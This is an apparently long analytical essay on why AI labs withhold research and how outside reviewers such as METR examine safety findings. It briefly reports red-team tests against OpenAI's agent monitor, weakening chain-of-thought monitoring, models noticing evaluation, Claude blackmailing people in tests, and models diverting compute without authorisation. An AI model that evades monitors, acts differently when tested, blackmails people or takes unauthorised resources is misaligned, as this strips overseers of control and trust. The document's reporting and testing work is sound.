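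The paper described the design in enough detail for others to build it. OpenAI did so within a year, and the T in GPT stands for "transformer". In *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation*, Albergotti (2024) credits the paper's wide circulation with speeding up the development of large language models, including OpenAI's. In *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, Mora presents the embargo as Google's way to stop giving its rivals this kind of help. One DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that it was hard to imagine the lab releasing the transformer papers now.

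It is less clear that an embargo would have helped. A six-month delay would have pushed OpenAI's first GPT model from mid-2018 to the end of that year at most, and ChatGPT did not appear until November 2022. Google had more than five years to build such a product first. To keep the transformer from OpenAI, Google would have had to withhold the paper indefinitely and stop its authors from taking the idea to other companies. Google's managers would also have had to recognise the paper's importance before publication, although its main experiments were on machine translation.

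Google also benefited from publishing the transformer design. Researchers elsewhere spent years making transformers faster and learning how to scale them up, and Google could use whatever they published when it built Gemini. Nobody can say whether that was worth more to Google than keeping the design to itself would have been.

### How the rules tightened, and what has changed since

Google had begun to restrict publication two years before the Financial Times report. In May 2023 the Washington Post reported that Google's head of AI research, Jeff Dean, had told staff in February, three months after ChatGPT's release, that they could share papers only after the company had turned the work into products. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, and ITdaily traces the change in publication policy to that merger. Teams working on Gemini products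 have since had more resources than teams doing research.

Other companies were also becoming more secretive. Albergotti wrote in February 2024 that leading AI firms were asking employees to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers. When he asked the head of one major AI company about publishing its discoveries, the executive looked at him as if he were crazy. Albergotti also reported that Anthropic held back its capability findings "for competitive purposes". Anthropic had given a different reason in 2023, saying that it did not want to speed up AI progress. It may have had both reasons, since withholding findings serves both aims.

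In August 2026 Google drew DeepMind closer to the rest of the company. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, moved from chief executive to chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, reporting directly to Google's chief executive. DeepMind engineers said the lab was losing some of its independence, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep its separate leadership and research autonomy. If the engineers are right, commercial managers will probably have more influence over what the lab publishes.

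In September 2026, Google also opened a new outlet, the DeepMind Institute, where its own researchers and outside academics discuss how artificial general intelligence might affect society. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, DeepMind Launch Institute To Examine Artificial General Intelligence, Says Report* lists economic policy and the transparency of models' reasoning among the institute's first subjects. Google can publish essays on these subjects without revealing to competitors how it trains Gemini.

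### Why two labs may both withhold

An invented example shows why competition pushes labs towards secrecy. Suppose labs A and B have each made one useful discovery. A lab that publishes gains 1 point because it attracts recruits and outsiders improve on its work, but loses 3 points because its rival catches up and wins some of its customers. The rival gains 4 points from a method it did not have to discover.

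| | B publishes | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A publishes | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −2, B gets 4 |
| A withholds | A gets 4, B gets −2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B publishes, A gets 4 points by withholding and 2 by publishing. If B withholds, A gets 0 by withholding and −2 by publishing. A therefore does better by withholding, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both withhold and get 0, although each would get 2 if both published. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

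The result depends on the publisher's own benefit (r), its loss from giving up its lead (c), and the rival's gain (g). A lab that cares only about its own score publishes if r is greater than c. Both labs would be better off publishing if r + g is greater than c. The dilemma arises when c is between r and r + g. Here, r is 1, c is 3, and r + g is 5.

This may explain why the same companies published so freely before 2022. Few of them sold products that depended on a language model, so losing a lead did them little harm (c was low), and they badly wanted academic recruits (r was high). c rose after ChatGPT showed how much money a better model could bring in.

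Two companies that deal with each other for years can sometimes escape such a dilemma, because each can threaten to stop cooperating if the other does. This is difficult with research because a lab can't see what its rival withholds. The rival could publish its minor results, hide its best ones and still appear to cooperate.

The table also covers only the two labs, so the outcome that earns them the most points may not be the best one for the public. Universities and small companies would gain if both labs published. Josh Albrecht, chief technology officer of the start-up Imbue, told Albergotti that most of the largest and most successful AI companies were building on work from Google or universities. But if Bostrom was right about races, publication would leave the labs less time for safeguards.

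### What favours publication

For about a decade, technology companies attracted academics with high salaries and a promise that they could keep publishing. DeepMind's recruiting has weakened since it began to break that promise. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. DeepMind hired about 12 of them for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two by the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have removed one of the lab's main attractions.

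The two things happened over the same period, but the figures are poor evidence that one caused the other. Staff who spoke to Nolan blamed several things, including large cash offers from rivals, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Where the researchers went also counts against Zeki's explanation. A quarter of those who left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic, and 14 per cent went to OpenAI. Anthropic hired 22 people for each one it lost. People who cared most about publishing freely are unlikely to have chosen two companies that keep their methods secret, though some may have gone to Anthropic for its more open safety research.

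Once most of the leading labs restrict publication, each may risk less by blocking a paper, because researchers who object have fewer places to go. Universities remain an alternative, but they often lack the computing power these researchers would need. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, is trying to make openly published work more attractive, according to *Billionaire Databricks and Perplexity Co-Founder Pitches AI Researchers* (Bratton, 2026).

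One scientist told the Financial Times that being unable to publish was a "career killer". A delay can also harm a career. DeepSeek published its reasoning method about four months after OpenAI announced o1, so a DeepMind researcher with a similar method under a six-month embargo would have lost the credit for it. The embargo might have given Google little advantage, because a single paper normally contains only a small part of the field's progress over six months.

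A company that gives away a method or a model can make it a standard that others build their tools around, which makes the company's later products easier to adopt. Google still does this with Gemma, its family of open-weight models. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* says that Gemma 4 comes from the same research and training infrastructure as Gemini 3. Google gives outside developers a working model but keeps Gemini's weights private.

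Withholding research can also damage goodwill toward a company. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, head of the research-software company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that DeepMind's restrictions marked the end of an era of openness. She thought the lab would not release AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, so readily under the new rules. The reported embargo covered generative AI, so it might not have applied to AlphaFold. But her worry had some basis. When DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024, it withheld the code and did not release it for academic use until that November, after scientists had protested.

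Society can also lose ideas that a company has no use for. Albergotti's example is a simpler type of computer processor that IBM conceived in 1975 and then set aside. Researchers at Berkeley heard about it five years later and developed it with government money. Processors of this type now run nearly every smartphone. If IBM had kept the idea entirely secret, that work might have started much later.

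### How little AI start-ups publish

In July 2026 Quentin Loisel, Alejandro Sandoval-Lentisco and John Ioannidis posted a preprint, *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*. A unicorn is a start-up worth at least $1 billion. Ioannidis, a Stanford professor known for his work on unreliable medical research, had earlier criticised the blood-testing company Theranos for making claims without published evidence. Investors had valued Theranos at $9 billion before it turned out to be a fraud.

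The team looked at 317 AI companies and their papers from 1998 to 2025. It counted a paper only if a company had led the research. Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* gives the main results.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Companies that had led no paper | 166 of 317 (52.4%) |
| Companies with at least one paper cited more than 200 times | 24 (7.6%) |
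| Share of the world's AI papers in 2025 | 950 of 919,486 (0.1%) |
| Share of the group's papers from the top 16 companies | 59.9% |
| Share of the group's citations from the same 16 | 92% |

Three companies received nearly three-quarters of the citations: OpenAI with 39.4 per cent, the Chinese facial-recognition company Megvii with 26.6 per cent and Hugging Face with 6.9 per cent. Even at OpenAI, which has about 4,500 employees, only eight people had written five or more papers. That comparison somewhat exaggerates how little OpenAI publishes, because many of its employees do not do research.

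The preprint credits a company only with papers it led. If a professor leads a study with three engineers from a start-up, the start-up gets no credit. Such collaborations are common, and according to MIT Sloan the number of papers with co-authors from industry has nearly doubled since 2000. The preprint therefore shows that over half the companies led no papers, not that they published "zero research papers", as Herald Business' headline says. The team also acknowledged that it would miss research whose authors did not disclose their employer.

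A count of scientific papers also leaves out much of what AI companies now release. Anthropic and OpenAI put important results in blog posts and system cards, and other developers publish code or weights. A company could disclose a lot this way and still score zero. But none of these releases has to pass peer review, so they do not fully answer Ioannidis's concern about checking. A long list of papers does not prove openness either, since a simple count would treat OpenAI's report on GPT-4 the same as its far more detailed paper on GPT-3.

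Many of the 317 companies may have had little to publish. A business that builds an application on another company's model can be worth $1 billion without doing any research, so the figures don't measure how many firms are hiding discoveries. They also exclude Google DeepMind, which belongs to a listed company and is not a start-up.

The team found almost no correlation (0.017) between a company's valuation and its number of papers, and concluded that investors virtually ignore a company's academic record. That goes a little too far, because every company in the sample was already worth at least $1 billion. Papers might help a young company raise its first money or hire its founding scientists, and a comparison among companies that had already succeeded would not show this.

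Mohamed Abdalla, a computer scientist who studies industry's influence on AI research, responded to the findings by saying that companies exist to make money. Ioannidis and his colleagues partly agree, since they accept that protecting proprietary technology is a legitimate business choice. The profit motive explains why a company might publish nothing, but customers still have no better way to check what the company tells them. This matters most in fields such as medicine, where Ioannidis's team warned that ineffective or harmful AI tools could spread before anyone had tested them properly.

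### Silence to protect a reputation

A company may also withhold a finding to avoid losing customers, even if its rivals could not use it. If DeepMind blocked a paper because Gemini compared badly with other models, publication would have shown customers which model to buy while teaching competitors little about how to build a better one. The same motive can apply to safety results.

OpenAI faced a similar complaint about its economic research. In December 2025, Wired cited four people close to the matter who said the company had become reluctant to publish work on the economic harm AI might do. At least two members of its economic research team had left in the preceding months. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message to colleagues that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company.

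Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered in a message to staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects. But he said OpenAI was more than a research institution because it also put AI into the world. He said people therefore expected it to take responsibility for the results, and that it should build solutions as well as publish research on problems. A spokesperson told Wired that the team did rigorous work, including research on where AI might cause disruption.

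Kwon's reply gives managers a reason to hold back a finding until they have a solution to offer with it, though it does not ban bad news. For a problem as large as lost jobs, finding a solution could take a long time. University economists can study employment from public records, but they cannot see how hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT at work unless OpenAI shares its data. If the company publishes only the welcome results, governments will underestimate the disruption they need to prepare for.

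Contracts can also keep former employees silent. In October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had resigned from DeepMind over Google's military work, told the BBC that her contract forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life. Other British staff then found the same clause in their contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. British law voids such a clause where it would prevent a protected disclosure, which covers information about crimes or dangers to health and safety that a worker reasonably believes it is in the public interest to disclose. A researcher who thinks only that a model is less safe than its maker claims may not be sure that saying so would qualify.

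One employee quoted in NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* said the public often had no other way to find out about AI's harms. Google replied that it had always encouraged open discussion of safety. On 30 October, an executive told staff that Google would not enforce the lifetime restriction against people who leave, and the company has removed it from contracts for new employees. Existing contracts still contain the restriction, and staff have asked Google to remove it from those too.

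## Safety findings shown only to selected outsiders

Withholding safety research is harder to defend than withholding methods that make models more capable, because a safeguard known to only one company doesn't protect anyone else's models. As a compromise, some developers and researchers have shown sensitive findings to selected outsiders under conditions.

### Why a company might keep a safety result private

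Most unpublished safety work probably stays unpublished because writing a paper takes time and many results are too small to justify it. But a company can also benefit from withholding findings. Business customers want reliable models, so a method that prevents failures is worth keeping from rivals. A company that expects stricter laws may want to be the only one ready for them. Publishing bad results also attracts bad press. After Anthropic published reports of Claude blackmailing people in tests, many news articles vilified Claude, and some readers thought the company was being punished for its openness.

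Sandhaus and colleagues found in 2025 that makers of self-driving cars similarly kept crash data to themselves, partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

The evidence that AI developers suppress safety findings for profit is thin. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. A former policy researcher there described a growing number of requirements to meet before publication, and found it much harder to publish on a problem without a solution. That fits what Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, told his staff about economic research. But another former employee said the company's Superalignment team had mostly been free to publish. At Anthropic, a senior researcher said in late 2023 that the policy was to publish safety work even when it hurt the company commercially, though not all of it was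 published. These are a few people's recollections, and none shows that a company suppressed a particular safety result for profit.

The commercial motive is also weaker for methods aimed purely at catastrophic risk. A bank that buys an AI model cares whether it makes mistakes in the accounts. But the bank would bear only a tiny share of the harm from a global catastrophe, so it has little reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to contribute to one. Such methods are a poor selling point, and a company loses little by sharing them. In practice, though, commercial and catastrophic risks overlap. A model that diverts computing power to unauthorised tasks costs its owner money today, and may also be an early sign of much more harmful behaviour.

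The most respectable reason for secrecy is that some safety research is dual use. Much of the large developers' safety research concerns scalable oversight, or ways for people to supervise models on tasks too difficult to check directly. These methods can also help train more capable models, as learning from human feedback did. Companies could share such findings with one another through an industry body and keep them from the public. This would spread the safeguards, but it would not help the public judge whether a company's claims about its own safety are true. The largest developers also have not published their existing agreement in full, so outsiders cannot tell how it is enforced.

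### METR's review of Anthropic

An outside reviewer can make that judgment for the public if the company lets it see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came from one such arrangement. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, its staff investigated whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from using AI to do the research, and whether anything was likely to slow progress down. If AI greatly speeds up its own development, risky abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them.

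METR got most of the data it asked for. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces its list, which includes:

- test scores for unreleased models;
- records of training compute and of how efficiently Anthropic used it;
- staff numbers, and which people were responsible for which advances;
- internal surveys and documents on what AI contributed to the research;
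- about 15 interviews with important staff, on agreed subjects that excluded the most sensitive ones.

Anthropic refused a few requests for information it considered too sensitive. Two of its researchers met often with METR's staff and helped with the analysis. Few people knew the subject better, which made them useful guides but also gave Anthropic some influence over how METR understood the data.

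Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. They attributed most of the speed-up to AI, and saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, though they were not confident about that.

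METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but it kept METR's main conclusions about risk. METR could not veto the cuts, but it could tell readers that Anthropic had made them and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. It did both, and added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

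### How much a reader can check

Readers can check the claim about speed better than the claims about its cause. The published estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025 the index has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers statistical error in the growth rate, but not the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing. The tests favour tasks whose answers are easy to verify. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR's own range of 1.3 to 3 is wider and is based on judgment rather than calculation.

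The estimate also depends on models the public cannot use. Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.7 times in the Haiku 5.5 system card. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. As thezvi notes, one could still argue from the released models alone that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. This part of the report may become easier to check if Anthropic releases the newer models, since outsiders could then test them. Anthropic could speed up this checking by publishing the scores.

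The cause of the speed-up is much harder to check. METR attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and said it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Some of the evidence it could publish is poor. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR gave these answers very little weight because staff had put little effort into them and one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

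Readers have therefore seen the weaker part of METR's case, and anyone who finds it unconvincing cannot know whether the rest would change their mind. METR acknowledged that the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. It told readers they had to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal for such important questions.

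A companion paper, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), shows more clearly what private access can add. In August Anthropic published a risk report that acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a doubling. METR also read the private version, which, according to the paper, gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

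The public wording was consistent with a figure of 1.97, but few readers would have guessed that the company was so close to the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR said publicly that the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a criticism nobody could have made from the public report alone.

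### The pledges to admit embedded evaluators

METR's staff studied Anthropic for 11 weeks, whereas an embedded evaluator would work inside a company continuously and could notice a problem before the company had decided how to describe it. In September 2026, as part of his call for the industry to slow down, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting such evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the commitment.

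Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the work behind the METR report had begun well before the company's pledge and was separate from it. But he thought the work showed why embedded evaluators were a good idea.

OpenAI has also given outsiders access since September. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehaviour. They found several new weaknesses. The work was valuable, but it was a short test of one system. METR had published the results of a similar three-week test at Anthropic in March, six months before anyone made a pledge. Neither exercise shows that a company now has permanent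 evaluators inside it.

The word "embedded" also describes only where evaluators work. An evaluator in the company's office may still need its permission to examine a training run or publish anything about it. Evaluators who share an office with the company's staff for a year may also become reluctant to embarrass them. For the pledges to be worth much, Anthropic and OpenAI would have to settle what the evaluators can see, what they can publish, and who can dismiss them.

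### Sensitive data held by a third party

Biologists have tried a different arrangement. On 2 October 2025, *Science* published a paper by Microsoft researchers and others on whether the software that screens synthetic DNA orders can detect dangerous proteins designed by AI. Some of the data could have helped someone get a dangerous order past the screening.

*Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for others to reproduce the work, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft scientist who helped lead the project, was not surprised, since the team had left out details to prevent the wrong people from replicating it.

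The team published the paper and gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a tiered system covering both data and methods. Researchers who want the more sensitive material must apply to IBBIS, which decides how much to share with each person. Horvitz endowed the nonprofit to do this work, so applicants do not depend on Microsoft's goodwill for a decision. *Science* had never used tiered access before.

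The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) calls IBBIS a "neutral third party". That is a little generous, because the endowment came from one of the study's authors, and Microsoft said in a podcast that IBBIS's technical lead was another. An organisation in that position might be slow to approve an applicant who wanted to show that the study was wrong. However, an endowment gives the donor less influence than an annual grant he could threaten to stop, and people who know the data well are better able to judge which parts are dangerous.

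The arrangement has an important advantage over METR's, because IBBIS can approve any number of qualified researchers to look for mistakes, including ones who disagree with the authors. At Anthropic, only METR could do so. But Microsoft's team had an easier problem, because the dangerous details were mostly separate from the conclusion. The facts showing why Anthropic's research had sped up might be the same ones a rival would need to catch up.

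### Judging the reviewer and the terms

Arrangements for showing safety findings only to selected outsiders differ in how independent the reviewers are, how much they can see, what they can publish, and what the public can conclude from the results.

| | METR at Anthropic | The DNA-screening paper |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Donors fund METR, but Anthropic invited it and controls its access | An author endowed IBBIS, and its technical lead is a co-author |
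| Access | Most of the data METR requested | Approved researchers receive data and methods by tier |
| Publication | METR's conclusions and the existence of cuts; Anthropic may remove other non-public facts | The paper is public, and IBBIS controls the sensitive data |
| What the public can infer | One reviewer found the hidden evidence persuasive | Approved researchers can look for errors |

METR does not accept payment for its reviews, though AI companies give it free use of their models. In August it said it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it does not need the companies' money. But it still depends on their cooperation, and a company that dislikes a review can decline to invite METR back. METR's staff have described the companies' willingness to share information as a bigger constraint than METR's own capacity or expertise.

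So far this does not seem to have made METR timid. It publicly criticised the August report while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares on the stock market. In May, METR (2026) had published its original review of the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report, along with an updated review that anticipated changes to the report. It also explained how the two reviews differed, so readers can see whether METR softened its criticism after talking to the company.

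The choice of reviewer is a weaker point. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, may ask for an outside review of the risk report. It had not done so when thezvi discussed the August edition in *Anthropic Risk Report*. If the trust chose the reviewer and the questions, the company's managers would have less opportunity to pick a friendly reviewer. The Stanford report on foundation models had suggested a neutral board for much the same reason.

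METR has gained more freedom to publish. Under some older arrangements, it had to submit evaluation reports to companies for approval. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that gave it more editorial freedom. However, a company could withdraw unannounced at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR mentioned redactions only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that the pilot did not provide robust accountability.

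If companies can leave a review scheme silently, the published reviews can mislead readers even if every one is honest. Suppose ten companies join, and the reviewer finds six of them safe and four unsafe. If three of the unsafe companies leave before publication, the public sees seven reviews, six of them favourable. The share of safe companies then appears to be 86 per cent when it is 60 per cent. Publishing the list of companies that joined would remove most of this distortion, because readers could ask what had happened to the other three.

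The same caution applies when METR has published nothing about a company. Its staff have warned people not to assume that METR oversees all the large developers and would speak up if it saw something alarming.

When a reviewer publishes a verdict without the evidence, readers have to consider how likely the reviewer was to give that verdict even if it were wrong. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that progress has sped up. If the reviewer would report a speed-up 80 per cent of the time when there was one and 20 per cent of the time when there wasn't, a report of a speed-up should raise the reader's estimate to 80 per cent. If the reviewer would report one 80 per cent of the time in either case, the estimate should stay at 50 per cent.

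In METR's favour, its team had not expected a substantial speed-up, so the private evidence apparently changed its mind. But METR exists to study extreme risks from AI, and a finding of rapid acceleration makes its work look more important. Anthropic also had little reason to dispute the finding, because investors may like to hear that a company about to go public has doubled its pace. A second reviewer with different interests would make the conclusion considerably more credible, even if it had to accept the same redactions.

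### The case against publishing everything

McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying the material was commercially sensitive and might give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He called this a tradeoff and said Anthropic was still considering the pros and cons.

The safety half of this argument is plausible. METR saw how much various methods had improved Anthropic's training, and a competitor could use that information to decide what to try first. As with OpenAI's silence about GPT-4, though, the safety and business reasons apply to the same facts, and the company that profits from hiding them makes the decision. A reviewer who has read the hidden passages can check that decision. In its review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models, METR (2025) saw drafts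 with and without the redactions, and judged the cuts justified on balance by reasons Anthropic had stated publicly. A reviewer could do this routinely, and say which cuts it thought necessary for safety and which protected only the business.

An argument against publishing safety findings does not rule out showing them to selected outsiders. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee responsible for business and science, asked Anthropic for the full METR report, and the company refused because public disclosure could help other developers. In a letter dated 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for keeping commercially sensitive material from the public but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He added that the company's reasoning strengthened fears that AI developers were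 putting competition ahead of public safety.

Every extra reader adds some risk of a leak, which is why Conjecture kept its circles small. Anthropic could reduce that risk by letting a few committee members read the report in a secure room without taking copies. The committee would probably need a technical adviser to understand it, but could then question Anthropic about evidence that no outsider except METR has seen so far.

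## OpenAI's release of its pretraining scores in November 2026

Less than two weeks before Byrne's letter to Anthropic, OpenAI published internal figures that it expected to help its competitors. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, posted on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, charted how well the company's successive models had done in pretraining. This is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The chart runs from GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, to GPT-6.2 Astra and a further internal model.

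The Hindustan Times article *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes pretraining scores as closely guarded trade secrets. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 had included a similar measurement, but only to show that it could forecast the result of one training run. Pachocki acknowledged that the new figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. He published them because he thought the industry urgently needed shared safety measures, and he linked to Dario Amodei's September essay on slowing development.

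### What perplexity measures

A language model reads a passage one token at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To score it, researchers look up the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, take the natural logarithm, and average over the whole text:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Each p is the probability the model gave to one correct token, and n is the number of tokens. Researchers also call log-perplexity the cross-entropy loss. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

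In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that, after "I", a model gives "really" a probability of 0.5, then gives "like" 0.25 and "chocolate" 0.4. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.92, which average 1.00, so the perplexity is about 2.7. On average, the model's uncertainty was the same as in a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

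OpenAI's test text is a fixed sample of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. Pachocki gave these approximate scores in his post.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects major new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

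The last column is 1 divided by the perplexity. The conversions assume that OpenAI used natural logarithms, as Raschka and most machine-learning software do. Lambert's *Perplexity of a probability distribution* writes perplexity as a power of 2 instead. If OpenAI's scores used base-2 logarithms, 0.99 would correspond to a perplexity of 2.0 and 0.76 to 1.7, but the models would stay in the same order.

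The differences in score look small for models so far apart in ability. According to Pachocki, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could make good use of a chain of thought, and models scoring below 0.8 had "transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. The step from 0.76 to 0.70 would be slightly smaller than the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

### What outsiders learned about pretraining

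Before OpenAI published the chart, outsiders had to guess whether pretraining was still improving. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from October 2025, describes why many thought it had stalled. GPT-4.5 had disappointed people that February, and Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 had used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. The article's main explanation was that pretraining had paused temporarily because OpenAI lacked the chips for a much larger run and researchers had found cheaper ways to improve models.

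OpenAI's chart largely supports that explanation. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) reads it as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years later. GPT-4.5 was an exception and scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. Scores began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 is large.

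OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and spending on compute. It attributes a smaller part to AI systems doing research, though it says they have made "meaningful design contributions" to the most recent models. This is the company's own assessment and can't be checked from the chart. Raschka wanted to see the same scores plotted against training compute, which would show how much of the gain came from using more compute.

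### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki asked developers to find a comparable way to measure their models and then agree on a first limit, based on perplexity "and other measurements", that none of them would cross. They would also agree on a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. Once they reached it, they could pass the first limit and would then set another.

Pachocki's example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. In OpenAI's own tests, chain-of-thought monitors were worse at catching misbehaviour by Astra than by its predecessor. He expected them to get worse still as models reached the range of 0.68 to 0.70, and he expected models to notice more often that they were being tested. He wanted developers to have shared rules for evaluating such a model, and for attacking its safety case (the developer's argument that the model is safe to use),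 by the time anyone first used it.

The urgency came from OpenAI's results in mathematics. The company had tested its models on open problems for more than a year. When it upgraded to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, solutions to questions that staff had long thought about appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki thought pretraining research could change just as suddenly, perhaps as soon as 2027, because the field has often taken years to notice simple ideas. Better models would then find ways to train still better models, and he doubted research on alignment and monitoring could keep up.

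Mathematics is an imperfect guide to AI research, as Pachocki partly recognised. Mathematicians can check a proof by reading it, but researchers have to test a new training method on expensive chips, and some methods that work on small models fail on large ones. The need for experiments would slow such an avalanche, though a company with a million chips can run many of them.

The proposal is still an outline. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date for it. He said to expect surprises in the 0.68 to 0.70 range but did not propose it as the limit. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that the plan does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Those are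 the hardest parts to negotiate, because a company near the limit would want an easy milestone, while one far behind would lose nothing by asking for a difficult one.

### Does a lower score mean a more dangerous model?

Pachocki conceded that perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about. He values it because new abilities have appeared as it has fallen, but he said nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. thezvi quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky making the same point about the chart.

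The objection predates the chart. A LessWrong discussion, *are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage*, quotes a remark that GPT-3's score on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text for testing language models, did not explain why the model mattered so much. People were impressed that GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples, which they had no reason to expect from its score.

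This unpredictability supports Pachocki's case for having a limit but weakens his case for any particular one. Developers can test only for dangers they have thought of, whereas a limit on perplexity would also hold back abilities they had not thought to test for. But without knowing which abilities appear at 0.70, nobody can say whether that limit is too strict or too loose.

Thezvi also questioned how much of the gain in mathematics came from lower perplexity, since everything else about OpenAI's models was improving at the same time. The published scores cannot separate the two causes, but OpenAI could test this by giving several base models (models that have only been through pretraining) the same later training and comparing how well they do mathematics.

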